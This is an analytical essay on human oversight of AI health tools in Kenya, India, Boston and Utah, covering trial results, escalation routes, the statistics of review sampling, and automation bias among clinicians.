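Supporters of automated care often argue that critics wrongly compare it with a good therapist, when most people who need help don't see one and won't soon. Fewer than a quarter of people with or at risk of an eating disorder have access to an evidence-based programme, according to Linardon and colleagues. Supporters argue that for the rest, a chatbot that helps a little is better than nothing, even if a person would help more.

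The argument is strong where no service exists. The women in Tessa's trial were not in treatment for an eating disorder, so the course, which roughly doubled their odds of staying well, replaced no human worker. People on waiting lists are in a similar position. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) tested a rule-based chatbot with people waiting for eating disorder treatment. They would otherwise have waited without the session, and they kept their place in the queue for human care.

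Unguided programmes looked almost three times as effective against a waiting list as against other controls. Some researchers think being on a waiting list makes people do worse than they otherwise would, perhaps because they put off helping themselves until their turn comes. Linardon and colleagues reply that a waiting list is still a realistic comparison when most people get no care. They have a point, but many people without a therapist can get a self-help book, and the benefit is much smaller against controls of that kind.

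Evidence that software is better than nothing also has to come from the software people will actually use. Tessa's trial showed that a scripted course was better than nothing for women without an eating disorder. That result doesn't establish the same benefit for generated answers given to someone like Maxwell, for whom no reply would have been safer than a calorie target.

The argument is much weaker when an organisation closes a staffed service. NEDA's helpline answered about 54% of first contacts immediately, so for those people the alternative to Tessa was talking to a volunteer. For someone facing a ten-day wait, the alternative was closer to nothing, and a chatbot might have helped in the meantime. NEDA could have offered Tessa to people in the queue and kept the staff for everyone else. This would have augmented the staffed service and dealt with the waits, but not with the liability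 or the insurance premiums.

NEDA could answer, as it effectively did in its statement about two separate decisions, that it was going to close the helpline anyway. If the closure was unavoidable, it was right to compare Tessa with having no service. But an organisation that can choose whether to keep its staff should not be able to make its software look good by dismissing them first. It should have to show that the closure is justified compared with keeping the existing service, including its waits and untrained volunteers, and then that the software is justified compared with whatever else the same money could buy.

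Poorer countries, too, usually have options besides software and no help. The Healthy Activity Program in Goa provided a full course of counselling by supervised lay workers for $66 per patient. A district with no psychologist might be able to afford software alone, a few lay counsellors, or software with a lay guide who telephones each user once a week. The evidence on guides suggests that software with a guide deserves a trial against the other two.

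## AI systems tested with clinicians still in place

Researchers testing language models on real patients have mostly kept clinicians in place, either to treat the patients or to read what the software tells them. Many of the results are good, and a company that wants to do without the clinicians could cite them. But only some research teams counted how many of the software's mistakes the clinicians caught.

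### A second opinion for clinical officers in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship instead of a medical degree. Clinical officers in Kenya diagnose, prescribe and refer, often with no senior colleague to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, gives them a second opinion. Each time a clinician finishes part of the notes, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks it and a coloured signal appears. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious problem, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can then ignore.

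Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh that suggested a heart defect. She said she would have missed it "on any other day" and credited AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. AI Consult works only from typed notes, so its help depended on a trained clinician with a stethoscope hearing the whoosh.

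Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. The tool also ran silently for the others, so that Penda could record the alerts they would have seen. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees helped write the paper.

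Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) in relative terms. The table shows the approximate absolute reductions, along with results from a later randomised trial.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| First study: error in diagnosis | about 29% | about 35% |
| First study: error in treatment | about 49% | about 57% |
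| First study: patient not feeling better after 8 days | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Trial: treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Trial: death or hospital admission within 14 days | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The doctors who rated the visits found a treatment error in about half of those where the tool was used. Their ratings are an uncertain standard, though, because two doctors rating the same visit had an agreement of between 0.22 and 0.29 on whether it contained an error, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

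The tool had little effect until Penda's managers intervened. At the start, clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then had experienced users coach the others and told each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. A clinic that buys the software but doesn't provide this kind of supervision would probably see a reduction closer to 4%.

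The difference in how patients felt was not statistically significant, and only about four in ten answered the follow-up call. Patients are also poor judges of some errors. Those who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who got only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

Staff filed 12 safety reports, and Korom and colleagues found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool, although the silent version had produced several red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. Its alerts recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the display was still unreliable in the first weeks.

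The trial began four days after this study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors judged these events without knowing who had used the tool.

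Slightly more patients had treatment failure with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician the estimate favored the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 0.55 to 1.08). Patients in the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, which probably explains the reversal. Neither result is good evidence of a difference. The team designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, and a smaller benefit remains possible. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

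Clinicians with the tool had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). These improvements in their notes did not produce a measurable gain for patients within two weeks.

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They considered 92% safe or mostly safe and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The family doctors thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, the clinicians' usual mistake was probably to follow too little of it. But they were also free to reject bad advice, which may partly explain the lack of harm in the trial.

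Reviewers linked none of the six deaths or 27 hospital admissions to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. They also excluded anyone who needed emergency care on arrival, so the trial provides little evidence about the cases in which a wrong answer would do the most harm.

### A chatbot for village health workers in India

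The clinical officers at Penda could treat patients with or without the software. ASHAs, India's village health workers, have three to four weeks of initial training and rely much more on having someone to ask. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that answers ASHAs' questions in Hindi. GPT-4 writes the answers from official guidelines and training handbooks.

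The team adapted ASHABot from a system for cataract patients in which an expert checked every answer. They dropped that check because the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs were too busy. The nurse-midwives received only the questions the chatbot could not answer from its documents, and at least three of them had to agree before it passed on a reply. Most answers reached the ASHAs without an expert reading them first, though the researchers call this design "experts-in-the-loop".

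Over 107 days in 2024, 20 ASHAs sent the chatbot 1,612 clinical questions, and it forwarded 264 of them to 15 nurse-midwives. The nurse-midwives reached agreement on 19 of these (7%). Their answers took 59 hours on average, and by then the ASHAs had usually found out some other way.

The nurse-midwives had understandable reasons for not replying. Nobody paid them for the extra work, some questions lacked essential details, and some nurse-midwives feared leaving a record of what they did not know. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said. A service's software can therefore include an escalation route that barely works in practice. The lack of replies did limited damage in Rajasthan because the ASHAs could still ask a nurse-midwife or doctor in person.

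If the chatbot gave a wrong answer confidently, the nurse-midwives would not have seen it. In a pilot, field workers judged 9 of 299 answers (3%) inaccurate. At that rate, about 40 of the chatbot's answers to 1,348 clinical questions during the study would have been inaccurate, though corrections after the pilot may have reduced the number. Two doctors who checked samples before launch gave average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%. Researchers and staff from their partner charity, Khushi Baby, monitored the conversations, but the ASHAs' supervisors could not see them.

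That privacy let ASHAs ask about sexual health and about basic facts that supervisors had scolded them for not knowing. It also kept at least one mistake from a supervisor. In a crowded session, an ASHA gave two babies each other's vaccines. She asked the chatbot, which told her that the babies could have the missed vaccines the next month. She felt relieved, and said she would otherwise have gone back to their homes repeatedly to check on them.

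The chatbot's advice on timing may well have been correct, but those visits could have revealed a reaction to the vaccine, and a supervisor who heard about the mix-up could have changed how the sessions ran. Ramjee and colleagues conclude that such chatbots should supplement supervisors, not replace them. The ASHAs might not use them that way, since they said they would be more inclined to believe the chatbot than their nurse-midwife if the two disagreed.

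### Software that trains workers or rates their sessions

Role play with software is a lower-risk use, because no patient is involved. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) had 20 ASHAs take a phone call from someone playing a woman with worries about family planning. The ASHAs often responded to social or practical worries with more information about health risks, or promised help without saying what it would be. The researchers then tried a chatbot that let ASHAs practise such conversations.

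The study explored how to design the training and did not test whether it improves counselling. It found a risk that ASHAs would use the chatbot in their real work, as several wanted to play its audio to a patient's family or ask it clinical questions. Sehgal and colleagues advise using it only for rehearsal. They also warn against scoring workers on whether they give a prescribed response or persuade the patient, because good counselling can serve a woman well even if she declines contraception.

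Software that rates sessions could take over part of a supervisor's case review, so it needs stronger evidence. In *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write supervision reports and sort sessions by urgency. On 22 test sessions, it identified counselling techniques correctly in 95% of cases but risk in only 64% (41% to 85%). The abstract reports the 95% figure but not the 64%, although a supervisor deciding which session to read first would care more about risk.

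The test sessions were screening interviews run by a virtual agent, so they involved no therapist. Simple text-matching rules produced the labels that counted as correct, so even the 95% figure measures agreement with those rules, not with an experienced supervisor. Sharma and colleagues say their system cuts the wait for review from 72 hours to about 10 seconds, but that is the time the software takes to write its report, and a patient in danger still has to wait until a person reads it.

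The Penda data offer a better test of software as a reviewer. Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the same rating form the doctors used. For errors in history-taking, agreement between GPT-4.1 and a doctor was slightly higher than agreement between two doctors (0.28 against 0.26). But the estimated reduction in treatment errors from AI Consult was 21.5% based on GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 12.7% based on the doctors' ratings.

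One possible reason is that clinicians with the tool had learned to write notes that passed one OpenAI model's checks, and a second OpenAI model then graded those notes. Any service that uses similar software both to coach workers and to rate them could end up with ratings that overstate the quality of its care. To check for this, a service could have human experts rate some of the same sessions, as the Goa programme did when it tested peer ratings, and include sessions with known danger signs.

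### Google's AMIE at a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a chatbot from Google, at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. Up to five days before an urgent care appointment, 100 adults described their problem to AMIE in a text chat. AMIE asked questions and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. It also drew up a plan for tests and treatment, but neither the patients nor their clinicians saw it.

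One of seven specially trained physicians watched each chat live through screen sharing, with camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else;
- the chat caused the patient serious distress;
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

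No physician stopped a chat with AMIE. After each chat, the supervising physician talked to the patient on the video call, answered questions and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. A different clinician then saw the patient at the appointment.

The physicians did speak up in three cases, during the chat or at the end. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had mistaken the date of a past operation for a future one. Two more patients left the study midway because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or a mental health problem, which the study excluded. The initial screening had missed both because the recorded reason for each appointment was something else.

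AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who went to their appointments, and its first suggestion was right for 55. Physicians who compared AMIE's plans with the clinicians' plans, without knowing which was which, rated them about equally safe but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value. This was a good result for AMIE, because the clinicians had an examination, the patient's records and usually AMIE's own notes to work from. But the physicians rated only written plans, and no patient received care based on AMIE's plan.

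The appointment was meant to be another safeguard, but it was less reliable than the live supervision. In 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians returned, they said they had not had a chance to read the chat or its summary before the appointment. These clinicians could still examine the patient and ask their own questions, but they could not have spotted a mistake in the chat.

### Approval before advice and monitoring after it

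In 2025, Elahe Vedadi and colleagues at Google tested a stricter arrangement in 60 simulated cases, with actors as patients. This version of AMIE took the history but could not give individual medical advice. It sent a physician a summary, possible diagnoses, a plan and a draft message. The physician could edit them and decided what the patient would be told. According to Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE gave the physician better material than nurse practitioners, physician assistants or primary care doctors did. These clinicians had to work by text under the same ban on advice, which is not how they normally practise.

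Approval stops a bad plan before it reaches the patient, whereas the live supervisor in Boston had to notice a problem as it happened. Approval protects less well against a poorly taken history. If AMIE failed to follow up a hint like Mrs Banda's remark about her children, the summary might give the physician no reason to suspect a problem.

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, had a third kind of monitoring. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested it in a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, with 210 adults who had depression or an anxiety disorder or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. This is a large effect, though a treatment tends to look better against a waiting list than against another treatment.

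Staff read all of Therabot's messages, but only after it had sent them. They contacted users 15 times about safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from the chatbot, such as medical advice. This was 28 interventions for 106 users, or about one for every four, although some users may have needed several. The improvement in depression is therefore a result for Therabot used with staff oversight.

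The table shows who carried out the five oversight functions in each study.

| Study | Scope limits | Competence checks | Case review | Escalation | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult trial | Research assistants left out emergencies | Penda's quality team tested the tool before launch | Family doctors reviewed samples of notes and alerts | Clinical officers referred patients | The treating clinical officer; a safety board could recommend stopping the trial |
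| ASHABot | Doctors and researchers chose the source documents | Field workers and doctors rated answers before launch | Researchers and charity staff monitored conversations | Nurse-midwives, who rarely replied; ASHAs could also ask in person | The researchers and the charity, for the chatbot |
| AMIE in Boston | Clinic and research staff screened patients | Clinicians gave feedback during development; staff reviewed a ten-patient pilot | A physician watched every chat | The watching physician, then the clinician at the appointment | The hospital's physicians, under its ethics committee |
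| AMIE with actors | Developers barred individual advice | The study itself served as a test | A physician reviewed every case | The same physician | The same physician, though no real patient was at risk |
| Therabot | Researchers screened participants | The research team tested it during development | Staff read every message after it was sent | Staff contacted users | The research team |

Every study kept people in all five roles, but many of those people were researchers who would leave when the study ended. A hospital that adopted AMIE after the Boston study would have to find and pay its own physicians to watch the chats, or decide to use AMIE without them.

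### What a clean record under full review can show

Zero stops in 100 chats sounds like proof of safety, but the number of chats limits what it can prove. If every chat has the same chance p of needing a stop, the chance of getting through 100 chats without one is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

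If 3% of chats needed to be stopped, a study of this size would have about a 1 in 20 chance of recording none. The Boston result therefore makes a rate above about 3% unlikely but doesn't rule out a lower one. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If all those patients had used AMIE, a 3% rate would have meant about 44 chats in which a physician needed to step in.

| Chats in a row without a stop | Highest plausible rate | Stops per 10,000 chats at that rate |
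|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |

The first row of the table also applies to AMIE. Halfway through the study the chat became slow, so the team replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but the safety evidence for each version comes from only about 50 chats.

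Whether reviewers find an AI system safe also depends on what they count as a problem. In 2024, Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%).

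If the true rate in Penda's audit had been 7.8%, the chance of finding no cases in 100 would have been about 1 in 3,000, so chance is a poor explanation. It seems more likely that the panel looked harder or had a stricter definition of harm, although the tool or the mix of cases may have changed. The four stopping rules in Boston also left a lot to the observing physician's judgement. The physician who asked about a possible emergency could perhaps have counted that as a stop.

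Even a much larger study would not settle what happens when the reviewers leave. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake in a share e of cases, and reviewers catch a share c of those mistakes. The share that gets through is then

e × (1 − c)

If the software makes a dangerous mistake in 2% of cases and reviewers catch 95% of those mistakes, one case in 1,000 goes wrong with the reviewers and one in 50 without them. A trial that counts only the patients harmed would get the same result for a far safer program that makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases and has reviewers who catch none.

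Of the 115 harmful recommendations from the early version of AI Consult, clinicians kept 48 (42%) out of their final notes. This reduced the share of records with harmful advice from 7.8% to 4.6%, but the other 67 recommendations still got through. Full review can therefore be much weaker than it sounds, especially if the reviewer is busy and the software is usually right.

In Brodeur and colleagues' Boston study of AMIE, the supervisors hardly ever spoke, so nearly all the chats went much as they would have with nobody watching. The study is therefore better evidence of how AMIE would perform alone than the Therabot trial is for Therabot, because staff in that trial stepped in 28 times. But the Boston patients knew that a physician was watching. This may have led them to answer more carefully or feel safer, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that it could have improved the results.

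The patients were also a selected group. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and AMIE did not have to send anyone to hospital. Its 100 problem-free chats were with people who had fairly ordinary complaints and could use a laptop. They provide almost no evidence on whether AMIE would recognise a heart attack, which is one of the main things an unsupervised service would have to do.

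Researchers could learn much more from full review while it lasts. A supervisor could note every time she wanted to intervene, even over something minor, and speak only if waiting would be dangerous. The team would then have an estimate of e, which they need to decide how many chats to sample once full review ends. They could also include actors among the patients to describe emergencies.

Another option is Penda's silent mode, in which the software runs during ordinary visits without showing anyone its advice. Reviewers later compare that advice with what the clinician did and how the patient fared. This works well for software that reads notes. It is harder with a chatbot, because each question it asks changes what the patient says next, and reviewers cannot tell from a recorded conversation with a human counsellor how the patient would have answered the chatbot.

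## Reducing clinician review of AI decisions

An AI system saves doctors little time if they have to check every decision it makes. Companies therefore want to reduce this checking once their software has performed well under review. Utah has published a plan for doing this in stages. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system from the company Doctronic. Doctors review every renewal at first, and the plan later allows them to review only a small sample.

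### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test a product those rules might forbid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the renewals work. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title includes the word "Draft".

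The patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and whether the drug is still working. If the software judges a renewal appropriate, it orders a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list of 192 drugs includes blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and it has to pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

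The agreement withdraws the doctors in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, doctors still review every decision, but only afterwards.
- From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of performance and clinical outcomes.

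Other accounts of the phases vary. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also counts 250 patients. But JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* says that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says that they review the first 250 requests in each class. The drug list has nine classes, so by that count doctors would review 2,250 decisions before the software could act alone in all of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of all of them. The state can amend the plan in writing, so some of these accounts may describe later terms.

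The agreement sets no scores that the software must reach to move from one phase to the next. For the first phase it lists three measures: how often the software approves a renewal, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. None of these counts harm to patients, though Doctronic must separately report any harm it learns of. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the system must show consistent safety before the second phase begins, but it gives no figure either. The lay counsellors in Goa, by contrast, had to reach a set standard before they joined the trial.

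### The first months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The table scales them to 1,000 requests.

| | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 72% | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of these | 655 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of these | 698 |
| Software passed the request to a doctor | 28% | 280 |
| Doctor thought this overly cautious | 31% of these | 87 |

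When the first doctor did not agree to a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed the case and usually found the extra information unnecessary. That leaves about 22 requests in 1,000 that the software would have renewed but neither doctor would have, at least not yet.

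Most of those 22 renewals might have done no harm. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as posing between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

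The 97% figure is higher than the 91% partly because of how the reviews worked. The second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, they would probably have questioned some. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, says reviewers agreed with the software as often as with one another. This is a fairer comparison, but the slides give no numbers for it.

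The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They may have been conscientious, but Doctronic needs good results to move to the next phase. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The original plans lacked one, according to the critique summarised by Stanford Law School.

The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the software had collected, so they could easily miss anything it had not asked about, as could the physicians who read AMIE's summaries. In a memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) called a full health record "a clinical narrative" and the Surescripts data "a fill record". A fill record can show that a patient collected her tablets in March, but not that her blood pressure has since dropped too low.

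The memo nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full records or have a free video appointment. It argued that ordinary clinics and pharmacies also often renew prescriptions without full records, and that about a fifth of adults in Utah have no primary care provider whose records they could share. It also argued that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory tests.

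That last argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo, which proposes requiring current laboratory results to renew three drugs that prevent blood clots, apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. The memo also proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. These scope limits are sensible, but they also show that "routine renewal" covers drugs with very different risks, which a single count of 250 patients does not reflect.

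Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many of its escalations too cautious. The state says it welcomes caution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it. Tuning would save patients time, but the additional renewals would be borderline cases that the system has not been approving, so the results so far don't cover them. Doctors would need to review those cases before the company used the earlier results to support approving them.

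According to state data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic reported, people made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That is far below the 72% in the five-month results. The two rates probably cover different sets of requests, because the 2,317 may include requests from people who gave up partway or asked for a drug that isn't on the list.

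In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The latest confirmation that the pilot was still in its first phase came from Fierce Healthcare, seven months after the launch. The state has kept the pilot running, although most members of its medical licensing board asked in April for it to be suspended. The agreement's original 12 months ended in October 2026, and the state can extend it once, by up to a year. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic described the service as still available.

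### What reviews and samples can detect

Suppose the doctors find no serious errors in the first 250 reviews. The formula that applied to AMIE's 100 uninterrupted chats in Boston gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

The true rate could therefore be as high as 1.2%, or 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals. If a second phase of 1,000 reviews found no serious errors, this upper limit would fall to 0.3%. Both figures treat each patient as one decision and rely on the reviewers recognising every error.

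They are also averages across all the drugs. Only five of the 192 are blood thinners. If ten of the first 250 patients asked for one of these and doctors found no errors, the error rate for that class could still plausibly be as high as 26%. If the plan instead means 250 reviews in each class, the limit would be 1.2% for blood thinners too. Reviewing by class would take much longer for rarely requested drugs, but the doctors have the least evidence about those drugs.

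Later pilots in Utah begin with fewer reviews. In September 2026, Nolla Health launched an app that issues first prescriptions for acne creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The software uses photographs of the patient's face and answers to structured questions to choose among approved treatments. It doesn't treat severe acne or prescribe tablets.

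| Stage | Doctronic renewals | Highest plausible error rate if clean | Nolla acne prescriptions | Highest plausible error rate if clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | 250 patients | 1.2% | 100 patients | 3.0% |
| Full review after issue | 1,000 patients | 0.3% | 500 patients, reviewed daily | 0.6% |
| Sampling | 5–10% each month | Depends on the sample | Weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

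Nolla's shorter first stage is defensible because a badly chosen acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner. Its daily reviews are also better than a review at some unspecified time "afterwards", because a doctor who spots a mistake the same day may still be able to ring the pharmacy before the patient collects the drug.

In new pilots, August AI plans to renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness plans to design pelvic floor exercise programs, though neither had started by early October. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, writes that the three new pilots could eventually provide care without human review. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, names another company, Legion. In its slides, the state asks the licensing board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

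The last stage of these plans, sampling, has the same weakness as listening to a tenth of counsellors' sessions. If 1,000 decisions contain 5 errors and doctors read a random 10% of the decisions, the chance that they read at least one of the errors is about

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

So there is a 59% chance that the month's review finds no errors. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of errors and the sample size.

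| Errors in 1,000 decisions | Chance that a 5% sample includes any | Chance that a 10% sample includes any |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 65% | 88% |
| 50 | 93% | More than 99% |

Sampling can still show that software has become much worse, for example after a faulty update. But with a 10% sample, the first error to reach a reviewer is, on average, the tenth to occur. And if reviews are monthly, a patient with a 30-day supply may have taken all of it before a doctor looks at the decision.

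A service can catch more errors with the same number of reviews by focusing on the riskiest decisions. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners, and these contain three of the five errors. If doctors review all 40, plus 60 chosen at random from the rest, they still read only 100 decisions but are certain to see those three errors. This works only if the service knows which decisions are riskiest, so it should always keep some random reviews to find problems that nobody expected.

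### Why full review can also fail

A doctor who reviews every case may still miss mistakes. An experiment that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948 showed how quickly attention fades. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a dial in small, regular steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

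People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers searching images of cluttered bags for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the bags did.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In a 2013 study in *PLOS ONE*, Karla Evans and colleagues slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in this set. When they read the same 100 images as a separate batch, they missed 12%.

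Improving the software can therefore make reviewers less likely to catch its mistakes. In the earlier example, reviewers caught 95% of a program's dangerous mistakes, and one case in 1,000 went wrong. Suppose an update cuts the mistakes from 2% of cases to 0.5%, but the reviewers now see so few that they catch only 70%. Then 1.5 cases in 1,000 go wrong, even though the program makes a quarter as many dangerous mistakes. These numbers are invented, and a smaller drop in attention would still leave patients better off. But a service can't assume that a reviewer who caught most mistakes in the first month will catch the same share a year later.

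Automation bias affects even a reviewer who is paying attention, because the software's answer can change what the reviewer thinks. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study in *Radiology*. They asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
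|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. A service that had its most junior clinicians do the reviewing to save money would be relying on those least able to resist a bad suggestion.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included checking its output. Half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning. The others saw advice without those errors and averaged 85%.

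Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with AI. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. Before the centres introduced AI, their doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate in procedures they still did without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

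This was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also did more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The fall is still large for experienced doctors over only a few months. If the loss of skill is real, it matters most when the software fails or the hospital switches it off. A doctor who only approves renewals prepared by software could similarly lose the habit of asking the questions herself.

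These experiments give good reason not to treat a doctor's signature as proof of safety, but weaker reason to remove the doctor. Mackworth's volunteers still noticed more than 70% of the jumps in the final half-hour, and the radiologists found 70% of the cancers in their ordinary work. At Penda Health in Kenya, clinicians kept only 42% of the harmful recommendations out of their final notes, but without the clinicians all of them would have stood.

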